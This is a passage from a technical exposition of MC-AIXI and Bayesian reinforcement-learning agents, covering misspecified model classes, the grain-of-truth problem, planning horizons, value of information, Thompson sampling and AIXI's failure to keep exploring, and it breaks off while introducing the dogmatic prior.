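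The test environment was a ten-by-ten maze containing one reward dispenser, which looked like an empty tile. The agent received a reward of −1 for each step, −10 for hitting a wall, and 100 with probability 0.75 in each cycle it spent on the dispenser. It planned six cycles ahead with 600 simulations per move. Each result is an average over 50 runs, typically of 200 cycles. The experiments compared two models, one in which the agent knew the maze and was uncertain only about the dispenser's location, and one in which it had to learn what was on each tile separately.

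The Bayesian agent earned significantly more with the second model, even though it began with less knowledge. With the first, it knew there was only one dispenser and stopped exploring as soon as it found that one. With the second, it had more reason to keep looking, but it had effectively stopped exploring by about cycle 150 with both models. An agent whose only reward was information also explored more with the second model, visiting 99% of the maze on average after 200 cycles, compared with 77% with the first.

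Several results suggest that the short horizon hurt performance. The Bayesian agent did worse when the dispenser gave a reward every time than when it gave one 75% of the time. If the dispenser is perfectly reliable, a single visit to an empty tile rules that tile out, so the agent may soon have no candidate tiles within its six-step horizon and nothing to plan towards. Thompson sampling did worse than the full Bayesian agent, partly because the environment it sampled often put the dispenser beyond its horizon. The gap narrowed when both agents had a horizon of ten and 100 milliseconds per move. In the maze with the reliable dispenser, the MDL agent did better than the Bayesian agent. The MDL agent's prior favoured locations near the start, so it checked those first, while the Bayesian agent's uniform prior led it deeper into the maze.

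Aslanides also reports a result that he could not explain. Two agents that sought improbable percepts instead of external reward collected more of the dispenser's reward than the Bayesian agent did with the same prior, horizon and number of simulations. They tended to stay at the dispenser because it was the only source of noise in the maze. Aslanides had expected the Bayesian agent's reward to be an upper bound. Giving that agent 2,000 simulations per move made little difference, and he thought a bug in the planner was implausible. The upper bound applies to an agent that plans exactly for the whole run. An agent that looks only six cycles ahead can collect less reward than one that explores more, so the result doesn't contradict the theory.

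Other agents have since come close to MC-AIXI's performance on the small 2010 problems, so a high score on these problems no longer distinguishes one good method from another. One of these agents keeps only one context-tree model and uses less time and memory than MC-AIXI.

In 2026, Kim and Lee ran a public Python version of MC-AIXI on three of the problems, with eight runs each, to compare it with their own agent, which learns to predict its future reward instead of planning. Their agent did better with the same computing time. But they had cut MC-AIXI's resources to keep the tests short, and on all three problems it had less than Veness and colleagues reported for near-optimal play. In Kuhn poker, it had 10,000 cycles instead of five million. In the four-by-four grid, it had 10,000 cycles instead of 25,000 and 40 simulations per move instead of 500. In rock-paper-scissors, it had the same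 number of cycles but 200 simulations per move instead of 5,000. The comparison shows that MC-AIXI does poorly with few computing resources, but it neither confirms nor contradicts the 2010 scores. Kim and Lee accept that MC-AIXI can play these games optimally with "orders of magnitude more compute".

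## What is lost when the true environment lies outside the class?

MC-AIXI's near-optimal scores came from small environments that its context trees could learn to predict. If no model in an agent's class is accurate, the agent still updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and plans with them, but it can become almost certain of a wrong model.

### How a Bayesian agent settles on a wrong model

Suppose a lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, but the agent considers only the probabilities 0.5 and 0.8 and gives them equal prior weight. If 60 of the first 100 pulls pay, the agent's posterior favours 0.5 by about 4,700 to 1. In general, if $\mu$ is the truth, and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are two models of it, then after $n$ observations

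$$\frac{w(\rho_1 \mid \text{data})}{w(\rho_2 \mid \text{data})} \approx \frac{w(\rho_1)}{w(\rho_2)}\, e^{\,n\,[\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\rho_2) - \mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\rho_1)]},$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence for a single observation. It is 0.020 for the model with probability 0.5 and 0.105 for the one with 0.8, so the odds grow exponentially. The posterior concentrates on the closest model, however far that model is from the truth.

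If a second lever is known to yield a reward of 0.55 per pull, the agent will eventually abandon the better lever and lose 0.05 per cycle from then on. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) warns of both confidently wrong posteriors and a total loss that grows without limit.

Which model is closest also depends on what the agent does, since the agent learns only from the histories it produces. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, therefore weight the divergence by the agent's own behaviour. In the simplest case, if the agent takes action $a$ with frequency $\sigma(a)$, its beliefs settle on the models $\rho$ that minimise

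$$\sum_a \sigma(a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid a)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot \mid a)\big).$$

A Berk-Nash equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that is optimal under the beliefs that it produces.

One of their examples is an instructor who praises or criticises a student's performance and then watches the student perform again. The performances are independent, so a good one is usually followed by a worse one and a bad one by a better one. The instructor attributes these changes to what she said. If she praises all above-average performances and criticises the rest, she will conclude that praise lowers the next performance by 0.8 standard deviations and that criticism raises it by the same amount. She then starts criticising some good performances too, although this harms her reputation. She now praises only the very best performances, which are followed by the largest declines, so praise seems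 even more harmful.

The instructor keeps trying both actions and still doesn't learn that neither has any effect. The pessimist at the two levers, by contrast, has the true environment in its class and would discover it by pulling the doubtful lever once.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Behaviour need not converge, and they cite earlier work on a monopolist who wrongly assumes that demand is linear in price, where in some cases no single price is stable. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) instead tracks how often the agent has taken each action, and shows that the posterior eventually concentrates, roughly, on the models that fit best when fit is weighted by those frequencies. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) describes the version for Markov decision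 processes, where the weights are the long-run frequencies of state-action pairs.

MC-AIXI learns from longer histories than these models do, but something similar happens at each leaf of its trees. The KT estimate approaches the frequency of 1s among the bits that reach the leaf, and the agent's actions help determine which bits those are.

### A reward that depends on an earlier bit

In one example environment, the agent chooses a bit in each cycle, and the environment then shows a random bit. The agent earns a reward of 1 if its action equals the bit shown $k$ cycles earlier, and 0 otherwise. An agent that remembers the last $k$ bits can earn 1 in every cycle.

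To predict the reward, a prediction suffix tree reads backwards from the reward bit, starting with the current observation, then the current action, then the previous reward. Each further cycle adds three bits. The relevant observation, from $k$ cycles earlier, is therefore bit $3k+1$, and the reward tree needs that depth to reach it.

Suppose the maximum depth is one less. In every context that the tree can distinguish, each action then leads half the time to a reward of 1, so all the estimates approach 1/2. The agent has no reason to prefer either action, and it receives about 1/2 per cycle where 1 is possible. A longer horizon, more simulations or more experience would make no difference. The agent's value estimates are still accurate, since it receives the 1/2 per cycle that it expects.

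An exception arises because the agent's own actions are part of its history and can carry the missing bit forward. With $k = 2$ and a reward tree of depth 6, again one level too shallow, the agent's actions might at first be controlled by someone else, who in odd cycles copies the bit just shown and in even cycles repeats the previous action. Each even action then equals the bit from two cycles earlier and earns a reward of 1. The odd actions are right half the time, so the average reward is 3/4.

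However, the agent would lose this advantage if it took control. A tree that splits on the current and previous actions estimates the chance of a reward at 5/6 if the two actions match and 1/2 if they differ. It doesn't reach back far enough to show that repeating an action was rewarded only because the earlier action had copied a bit. An agent that planned with this tree would repeat one action forever, which carries no information, and its average reward would fall to 1/2. The estimate of 5/6 would then fall towards 1/2 as well because, as with the instructor, acting on the beliefs changes the data they are based on.

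### The cost when the tree is deep enough

A greater maximum depth brings the environment into the class, but the agent may still learn slowly. With $k = 3$, the reward depends on only two bits, the current action and the bit shown three cycles earlier, so the rule has four cases. But the suffix tree must also split on the eight other bits it reads on the way to the earlier one, so it needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ leaves. Each additional cycle of delay multiplies the number of leaves by eight, so $k = 10$ requires about two billion.

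To show the effect of this, the table applies the earlier bound on prediction errors to the reward bit alone. It compares the 1,024-leaf tree, whose code is 1,023 bits long if the maximum depth is exactly 10, with a tree for the same four cases if the two relevant bits were the most recent ones. The smaller tree has four leaves and a 7-bit code. The last column gives the total error of a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2.

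| Cycles | Bound with 4 leaves | Bound with 1,024 leaves | Error if the prediction is always 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19 | 1,402 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 23 | 2,586 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 28 | 3,765 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 32 | 4,944 | 500,000 |

With four leaves, the bound guarantees that after about 22 cycles the agent has predicted better than a constant guess of 1/2. With 1,024 leaves, this takes about 4,300 cycles. *Context Tree Switching* (2011) states the corresponding bound for data compression. Over 10,000 cycles, context tree weighting might need 3,732 bits to encode the rewards with the larger tree, but at most 36 with the smaller one.

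These are upper limits, but the difficulty is real because each leaf learns only from its own data. If the agent acts at random, it takes roughly 7,700 cycles on average to reach all 1,024 leaves, compared with about 8 cycles for four leaves. An agent that already plays well needs fewer leaves, because earning 1 in each of the last three cycles fixes those three reward bits and leaves 128 possible contexts. But it has to learn to play well first, and one mistake takes it out of those contexts for the next three cycles.

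Veness and colleagues acknowledge that their agent will perform poorly if no suffix tree of bounded depth predicts the environment well, and they don't expect it to cope with real-world image or audio data. Even a 64-by-64-pixel black-and-white image takes 4,096 bits. If the reward depended on whether one particular pixel had changed since the previous image, the tree would have to split on more than 4,000 irrelevant bits to compare the two relevant ones. It would have over $10^{1200}$ leaves, and the agent would hardly ever reach the same leaf twice.

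### Accurate predictions with poor rewards

A low average prediction error doesn't guarantee a small loss of reward. Suppose each percept in the delayed-bit environment also contained 98 bits that never changed. An agent with too shallow a reward tree would predict 99 of the 100 percept bits as well as possible but still earn only half the available reward.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a similar problem with images. A model with limited capacity may learn to predict the background and ignore small moving objects, because the background makes up most of the average error. In a ball game on a screen of 10,000 pixels, such a model could get 99.9% of the pixels right while leaving out the ball.

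Researchers call this objective mismatch, because the agent learns its model to predict but uses it to plan. According to *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lambert and colleagues found in 2020 that a model's accuracy often didn't correlate with the agent's reward. The same survey notes that from a Bayesian perspective, learning to predict each step is theoretically optimal, since it provides all the information that planning needs. This argument is strongest when the class contains the true environment. If it doesn't, the agent has to accept some errors, and learning only to predict doesn't favor the errors that reduce its reward least.

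*Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation* (2021) tests this in a small Markov decision process by giving two learners the same increasingly restricted family of models. One learner fitted the transitions and rewards as accurately as it could, while the other chose its model to maximise the reward from the resulting policy. The researchers found the second learner's model preferable when the family didn't contain the true environment, because it used its limited capacity for what mattered to the agent.

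MC-AIXI partly avoids this competition for capacity because each percept bit has its own tree, so the reward tree doesn't have to share its leaves with the background. A different objective wouldn't help in the delayed-bit example, because no tree in the class reaches the relevant bit.

A flawed model of observations can also make reward predictions worse. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, points out that a planner needs reward predictions for situations its model generates, some of which may never occur in reality. An agent that learned about rewards only from real situations has no basis for predicting rewards in the unreal ones. Talvitie proves an error bound that accounts for the generated situations, and reports that learning rewards with them in mind can improve performance dramatically. MC-AIXI has the same risk because its planner samples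 observations from its model and then predicts rewards from them.

Another response is to plan for the worst case instead of searching for a single best model. Infra-Bayesianism replaces precise hypotheses with imprecise ones, each allowing a range of probabilities, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward in the worst case. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presents the first proof-of-concept implementation. In a test environment with unknown probabilities, the agent had a smaller worst-case loss than standard learning agents. It also chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box with money according to its forecast of the agent's choice. The implementation so far handles only problems with finitely many outcomes in which nothing carries over from one decision to the next, so it is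 still far from an agent that learns from histories.

### The grain-of-truth problem

An environment that contains a predictor is difficult for any Bayesian agent, because the agent may have to predict another agent as complex as itself. AIXI can handle a computable opponent in a computable game, since the two together form a computable environment, which belongs to AIXI's class. But AIXI is incomputable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is generally outside the class, where AIXI's learning guarantees do not apply.

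Adding environments that contain AIXI to the class doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the Bayes-optimal agent for the new mixture may again be too hard to compute to appear in any environment in the class. In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked for a reasonably large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class, and several impossibility results followed.

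Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, state the condition formally. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be a class of strategies and $\mathcal{G}$ a class of games. Player $i$ has a mixture $\xi_i$ and faces an environment $\sigma_i$, which consists of a game from $\mathcal{G}$ and opponents with strategies from $\mathcal{P}$. The classes contain a grain of truth if, for every player and every such environment,

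$$\sigma_i \ll \xi_i \quad\text{and}\quad \pi^*_{\xi_i} \in \mathcal{P}.$$

The first part means that the mixture gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability in the actual environment. The second means that the class includes a Bayes-optimal strategy for the mixture. A game with one fixed equilibrium strategy per player satisfies both parts trivially, but then the players have nothing to learn.

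MC-AIXI has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its trees use only a limited number of recent bits, but its choices depend on a search and on counts from its entire history. If two copies of MC-AIXI played each other, each would face an opponent that no tree in its class describes exactly. This problem didn't arise in the 2010 tests because the opponents in all three games followed fixed strategies.

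### Reflective oracles

The obstacle to self-prediction is that an agent can do the opposite of what is predicted. For example, a program can query an oracle about whether the program itself will print 1 with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite. Either fixed answer is wrong, since the program never prints 1 if the oracle always answers yes and always prints 1 if the oracle always answers no.

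A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random in some cases. It must answer yes if the probability is above the threshold and no if it is below, but at the threshold it may give either answer. In the example, it answers yes half the time. The program then prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the threshold, so both answers are allowed.

Wyeth and colleagues use the class of all strategies that a program with access to such an oracle can carry out. This class contains every computable strategy and the Bayes-optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. They prove that Bayesian players in a known, infinitely repeated game converge to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only their own strategy. If the players don't know the game, the result requires Thompson sampling, because a Bayes-optimal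 player may stop exploring too soon.

A 2016 conference paper by Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein was the first to present a solution of this kind, and Leike's thesis from the same year also includes one among its main results. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, now say that the conference paper didn't fully correctly formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because it focused on unknown games and Thompson sampling.

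At least one reflective oracle is limit computable, so a program can approximate the resulting strategies by revising its guesses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a better computability result than anyone has shown for exact AIXI, and they think reflective AIXI suggests an effective way to approximate it. They also call its unlimited use of computing power a serious limitation. Although the oracle makes an agent's beliefs about its equals consistent, calculating those beliefs still takes a lot of computation.

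### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI treats its actions as inputs that come from outside the world. An agent that is part of the world might instead look for one set of rules that explains both its percepts and its actions. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct version, joint AIXI, which applies a single universal distribution to the whole history of actions and percepts. Its hypotheses therefore gain or lose weight according to how well they predict both.

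Joint AIXI's actions, like AIXI's, may be harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so there may be no hypothesis that predicts them correctly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. They use the simplest environment, where each percept is one bit that copies the latest action. For some action sequences, joint AIXI never fully learns this rule. However long it runs, its probability for the correct percept keeps falling short of 1 by at least some fixed amount. AIXI's usual mixture avoids this problem because, like MC-AIXI's context trees, it does not score models on how well they predict actions.

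Part of the trouble is that the universal distribution's probabilities for the next symbol can sum to less than 1, because some programs stop printing. If we rescale them at each step to sum to 1, joint AIXI learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to stochastic environments, but the question is open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful action sequences itself, so the negative result doesn't show that it fails in practice.

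*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to give self-predicting agents a grain of truth. These agents form beliefs about whole "universes", which include the agent's own policy and any other agents. The class contains all computable universes. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma between identical copies, each can expect the other to make the same choice, so both have a reason to cooperate. In standard game theory, both should defect, which leaves both worse off.

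### An agent inside a larger world

A reflective oracle addresses a mismatch in computability, but it doesn't give an agent more memory. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent embedded in its world is always smaller than that world. They model the world as an unbounded system that can run any algorithm and changes according to local rules. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that turn black or white depending on their neighbours. An agent in such a world is a machine that occupies finitely many cells, so its memory is finite and it cannot produce some patterns of behaviour. More memory lets the agent do more, but the world always has greater capacity. AIXI escapes this limit only because it is unbounded and incomputable.

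Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent of this kind is suboptimal if it ever stops learning. But the proof assumes that the agent seeks interactivity, their term for behaviour that is complex but predictable from the agent's past, so it doesn't cover an agent that seeks reward. A small agent could still have an accurate model of everything that affects its reward, as MC-AIXI can in the delayed-bit environment if its reward tree is deep enough.

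## What is lost when learning and planning are kept apart?

An agent can lose reward because its planner ignores what it could learn, even if the agent's class contains the true environment. In this section's main example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.6, and a risky action gives either 1 every time or 0 every time. The agent assigns each case a probability of 1/2 and acts for 100 cycles.

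### The value of information

Under frozen-belief planning, an agent chooses actions as if its beliefs would never change. It expects a reward of 0.5 each time it uses the risky action, so it takes the safe one and receives 0.6. Because this gives it no information about the risky action, its beliefs stay the same in the next cycle. It therefore takes the safe action in every cycle, and its total reward is 60.

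With belief-updating planning, the agent can plan to try the risky action once and then adapt. If the action yields a reward, the agent keeps using it and receives a total of 100. If not, it switches to the safe action for the other 99 cycles and receives 59.4. The expected total is 79.7. An agent that knew from the start which case it was in would expect 80, so having to find out lowers the expected total by only 0.3.

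Both planners start from the same beliefs, and both expect a total of 50 from using the risky action throughout. They differ because only the belief-updating planner lets later actions depend on earlier results. The value of information measures what this is worth:

$$\mathrm{VoI} = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\max_\pi V(\pi \mid e)\big] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_e\big[V(\pi \mid e)\big]$$

Here $e$ is the result of an experiment, and $V(\pi \mid e)$ is the agent's expected reward from policy $\pi$ after that result. The agent chooses its policy after seeing the result in the first term and before seeing it in the second. The difference is never negative, and it is zero if one policy is best whatever the result. In the example, seeing the result raises the expected reward over the remaining 99 cycles by 79.2 − 59.4 = 19.8. The experiment itself lowers expected reward by 0.1, because the risky action has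 a lower expected reward than the safe one, so the net gain is 19.7.

MC-AIXI updates its beliefs during planning, so it doesn't have this fault. An exact planner that does the same would try the risky action with a horizon of just two cycles.

### When the information is far away

A longer route to the information makes the horizon matter much more. Suppose that the risky action is available only at the end of a path of $d$ steps, where a sign shows whether it pays. In each cycle before that, the agent can take the safe action, which returns it to the start, or take one more step, which pays nothing. At the sign, it can use whichever action is better from then on, with an expected reward of 0.8 per cycle. Over a horizon of $m$ cycles, the walk is worth taking if

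$$0.8\,(m - d) > 0.6\,m, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad m > 4d.$$

With $d = 3$, the horizon must exceed 12, the longest that Veness and colleagues used in their 2010 tests. At exactly 12, both plans have an expected total of 7.2. With the horizon of 4 that they used for Pac-Man, the agent has no reason to take even one step. A more pessimistic agent needs to look further ahead. If it gives the good case a probability of only 0.1, the horizon must exceed $16d$.

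A long life doesn't help if the planning horizon stays fixed. An agent that lives for 1,000 cycles but always plans 12 cycles ahead might never leave the start, and would then earn 600. Walking to the sign first would give it an expected total of about 798.

*Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) gives a general argument for this kind of failure. In its example, one action is known to give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and another gives the same reward with probability either 3/4 or 1/4. Under any deterministic rule that depends only on the agent's current beliefs, the expected loss grows in proportion to time for some priors. If the rule ever selects the known action, the agent learns nothing and repeats that choice forever. If the rule always selects the uncertain action, the agent keeps using it even when it is almost certainly worse. An exact planner with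 a fixed horizon follows such a rule here, but a planner whose horizon covers the rest of its life does not, because its choice also depends on how much time is left.

A longer horizon is the obvious remedy, but the agent needs four more cycles for each extra step of distance. In the cheese maze, with 2,048 combinations of action and percept per cycle, four more cycles multiply the number of possible futures by about 18 trillion. Sampling avoids listing them all, but the random part of each simulation chooses actions without using what the agent has observed. An agent that acts at random after reaching the sign earns 0.55 per cycle on average, whether or not it reads the sign. Reading the sign therefore raises the search's estimate of reward only after its tree has grown past that point and begun to favour the right action there.

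This is why Veness and colleagues call full Bayesian exploration intractable unless the horizon is "unrealistically small". They relied on the intuition that a little planning is often enough once the agent knows how its environment works. This was true of their small test problems, but they expected that harder ones might need a better solution. Other researchers had already found methods for Markov decision processes that provably limit how often an agent acts badly while it learns. Veness and colleagues left open whether similar methods exist for Bayesian agents that learn from whole histories.

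Agents often lack the computing power to plan nearly as far ahead as they should. Aslanides and colleagues gave each cycle 0.99 times the weight of the one before, but their agents usually planned only six cycles ahead, which covers about 6% of the total weight. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2014) calls the resulting options "two dismal fates": thorough planning with very simple models, or short-sighted planning with rich models.

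### Random exploration over several steps

MC-AIXI's random moves were meant to make up for its short horizon. They work well when a single unusual action reveals something, but badly when $d$ particular actions must be taken in sequence, because each wrong move sends the agent back to the start.

The table shows how long an agent takes on average to reach the sign by chance. The agent in the last column has a horizon of 4, so its planner always selects the safe action. In 10% of cycles, the agent replaces that action with a random choice.

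| Steps to the sign | Horizon needed to plan the walk | Cycles if every action is random | Cycles if 10% of actions are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 4 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | more than 12 | 14 | 8,420 |
| 5 | more than 20 | 62 | 3.4 million |
| 10 | more than 40 | 2,046 | 11 trillion |

The horizon needed grows in proportion to the distance, while the waiting time grows exponentially. However, random steps can bring the agent close enough to plan the rest of the walk. An agent with a horizon of 12 will finish deliberately once it is within two steps of the sign, so from three steps away it needs only one random step. From ten steps away, it still needs eight random steps in a row, which takes about 27 billion cycles at the 10% rate.

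Researchers use a test called Deep Sea to measure this problem. The agent crosses an $N \times N$ grid and finds a treasure only if it makes the right choice between two actions at every step. As *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) explains, the action that moves the agent right varies from cell to cell, so the agent can't succeed by repeating one action. A random policy finds the treasure with probability $2^{-N}$ per attempt. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) runs the test with $N$ up to 50, where random exploration would need about $10^{15}$ attempts. Each step along the path to the treasure also carries a small penalty, so an agent that follows the rewards it has seen so far learns to avoid that path.

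Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) argue in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* that reliably efficient learning requires deep exploration, which means choosing actions for what they will let the agent learn several steps later. In the experiments of *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022), tree searches that accounted for their own uncertainty needed far fewer attempts, and the number did not grow exponentially with grid size.

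The difficulty is even greater if the agent can avoid the penalty for exploring. *EUBRL* (2025) introduces a test called LazyChain, in which the agent starts in the middle of a chain and receives a penalty of 1 for every step towards either end, but can also do nothing. A short-sighted agent considers only the penalty for moving, so it may stay where it is indefinitely.

### Planning on one sampled environment

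Thompson sampling, which plans for one environment drawn from the agent's beliefs, can explore without a long horizon. In the original safe-or-risky example, an agent that draws a new environment each cycle takes the safe action once on average before trying the risky one. Its expected total is about 79.5, 0.2 below the best possible. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) recommends the method for problems like this, where the best way to find the right action is to test the most promising ones.

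It fails when the information has to come from some other action. Suppose one of two doors yields 10 every time the agent opens it, and the other loses the agent 100 every time. The agent thinks either door is equally likely to be the good one. It can pay 1 for a report that always identifies the good door.

In any single environment that the agent might draw, the good door is already known, so buying the report would only lose money. The agent therefore opens a door at once, expecting to gain 10, but its actual expected reward is −45. Over 100 cycles, its expected total is 945, compared with 989 if it buys the report first.

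If only one environment is possible and the report always has the same content there, the two terms in the formula for the value of information are equal. The agent would therefore refuse to pay even 0.01 for the report.

This argument applies to uncertainty about which environment is true, not to hidden facts that keep changing within a single environment. The Tiger test, for example, redraws the tiger's position for each game, so both positions are possible in the same environment. An agent that sampled this environment would still give up some reward to listen.

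Thompson sampling can lose much more when there are many possibilities. In an example from *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, only one of $K$ buttons gives a reward, which is 1 per press. An extra button gives a reward of $1/(2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the number of the good button, so pressing it once identifies the good button. The extra button is not the best one in any environment, so Thompson sampling never presses it and tries the others one by one. With $K = 100$ and 100 cycles, its expected total reward is 50.5, whereas pressing the extra button first gives about 99. A belief-updating planner would find this plan with a horizon of two cycles.

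Thompson sampling may even miss information that it could gain without lowering its expected reward. In another example from the same paper, one of 1,024 options is valuable, and the agent can test a whole set of options at once. If the set contains the valuable option, the reward is 1 divided by the size of the set. A larger set is more likely to contain the valuable option but gives a smaller reward, so every set of remaining options has the same expected reward. Testing half of the remaining options each time finds the valuable one in ten tests. Thompson sampling tests only one option at a time, because a larger set is never the best choice when the valuable option is known, and it may need more than a thousand tests.

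Despite these losses, Thompson sampling has a long-run guarantee, which *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) establishes.

### Predicting well and choosing well

Separation can also cause objective mismatch, the problem of a model that predicts well but guides choices badly.

Suppose each percept consists of an observation bit and a reward bit. The observation matches the previous one 90% of the time and has no effect on reward. The reward is 1 with probability 0.7 after one action and 0.3 after the other. The agent has two models, each too simple to use both patterns. The first predicts the observation from the previous one and gives each reward value a probability of 1/2. The second predicts the reward from the action and gives each observation value a probability of 1/2.

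While the agent acts at random, the first model saves 0.53 bits per cycle compared with guessing, and the second saves 0.12. Bayes' rule therefore favours the first model, by more than a trillion to one after 100 cycles. But that model gives the agent no reason to prefer either action, so an agent that relies on it earns about 0.5 per cycle, whereas it would earn 0.7 with the second model.

MC-AIXI's separate trees avoid this direct competition, but irrelevant bits still take computing time because the agent has to update and sample from a tree for each one.

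They also interfere with planning, because ρUCT searches every distinct history separately. Suppose every observation contains ten random bits, and the agent has four actions and 500 simulations per move. Each first action gets about 125 simulations, spread over at least 1,024 equally likely percepts. Hardly any percept comes up twice, so the search tree rarely grows beyond the first cycle, even if the model predicts rewards perfectly. A planner that ignored the random bits could combine these simulations and search much deeper.

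U-Tree has an advantage here because it tries to ignore distinctions that don't help to predict reward. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that having fewer states can speed up learning dramatically because there are fewer quantities to estimate. In MC-AIXI, the number of quantities to estimate grows with the number of different contexts, although the simplicity prior reduces the harm.

Exploration can go wrong in the same way if an agent values all information equally. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* describes a shop that may show a customer any selection of $n$ products. The customer picks a favourite, and the shop's reward is higher the more the customer likes it. Showing everything is always best, so the shop doesn't need to learn the customer's preferences. But if $n$ is large enough, an algorithm that also seeks information about the customer's full ranking will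 remove the favourite to discover the second choice, then remove that one too, and receive a lower reward each time.

### The case for separation

Separate learning and planning components are easier to improve and test. Veness and colleagues point out that a weighted average of two mixtures is itself a mixture over both model classes, so a designer can add a new kind of model without changing the planner. Designers can also improve the planner on its own, and a prototype that ran simulations on four to eight processor cores at once gave promising results. They can test one part at a time, as in the comparison of ρUCT with the one-step planner.

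Separation also makes it possible to prove results about each part and combine them. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in the true environment $\mu$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that the planner finds using the mixture $\xi$. Suppose that the mixture's estimates of the value of these two policies are wrong by at most $\delta$, and that $\hat\pi$ is within $\eta$ of the best policy under the mixture. Then

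$$V_\mu(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; V_\xi(\hat\pi) - \delta \;\ge\; V_\xi(\pi^*) - \eta - \delta \;\ge\; V_\mu(\pi^*) - \eta - 2\delta.$$

Better learning reduces $\delta$, and more simulations reduce $\eta$. However, $\delta$ has to cover the best policy as well as the one the agent follows, and MC-AIXI's on-policy convergence theorem doesn't guarantee this. In the safe-or-risky example, if the risky action actually gives a reward of 1, the frozen-belief agent underestimates it by 0.5 per cycle, and nothing it observes will correct the error.

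Finally, an agent can use one model for many goals. A mouse that has learned the layout of a maze can plan a route to a new target without relearning it. The knowledge-seeking agents that Aslanides and colleagues tested differ from the ordinary Bayesian agent only in what they maximise.

This is also a reason to predict details that don't affect the current reward. In the two-model example, an agent that kept only the second model would have to start learning again if its reward began to depend on the observation.

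If its goal changes, MC-AIXI can reuse only part of its model. It could keep its observation trees but would have to train its reward trees on the new rewards. But the observation trees' context includes past rewards, so a new reward scheme could also disrupt predictions about parts of the environment that haven't changed.

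## Would computing AIXI exactly remove these losses?

Computing AIXI exactly would remove several of these losses. If the reward depends on a bit shown ten cycles earlier, MC-AIXI needs a tree with about two billion leaves. A short program describes the same rule, so AIXI would give that program substantial weight from the start. AIXI also updates its beliefs while planning and looks as far ahead as its discounting warrants, so it would walk ten steps to an informative sign if its prior made the walk worthwhile.

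AIXI maximises expected reward under its own prior, so it tests a belief only when the test looks worthwhile under that prior. The test may not look worthwhile, and more computing power can't change that.

### AIXI can stop exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including stochastic ones. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. He proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior has this property, because in some environments the agent eventually stops exploring.

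*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* gives a numerical example in which the steady lever gives 1/2 and the doubtful one may switch from 0 to 1 at some unknown cycle. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the switch never happening and 1/4 to the doubtful lever giving 1 from the first cycle. Each cycle counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Pulling the doubtful lever once at the start has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it, so some early exploration is worthwhile.

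Suppose the agent tries the doubtful lever at cycle 100 and receives 0. This rules out every switching date up to then, and the probability that the lever will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. Another try now has a value of at most 0.455, so the agent pulls the steady lever instead. The steady lever gives no information about the doubtful one, so the probability stays at 1/103 and the agent never tries the doubtful lever again. If the switch comes at cycle 200, the agent receives half the reward it could from then on.

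The agent stops testing because a test reduces its immediate reward, and the remaining chance of success is too small to make up for the loss. It has calculated correctly, and its prior is not unusual.

### A prior that keeps AIXI on one policy

A worse prior can prevent exploration altogether. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, start with any computable policy $\pi$ and AIXI's usual mixture $\xi$. They define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do. After the first departure from $\pi$, it gives a reward of 0 for ever. They then form a new mixture,

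$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The new mixture still gives positive weight to every environment in AIXI's class, so it counts as a universal prior. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior.

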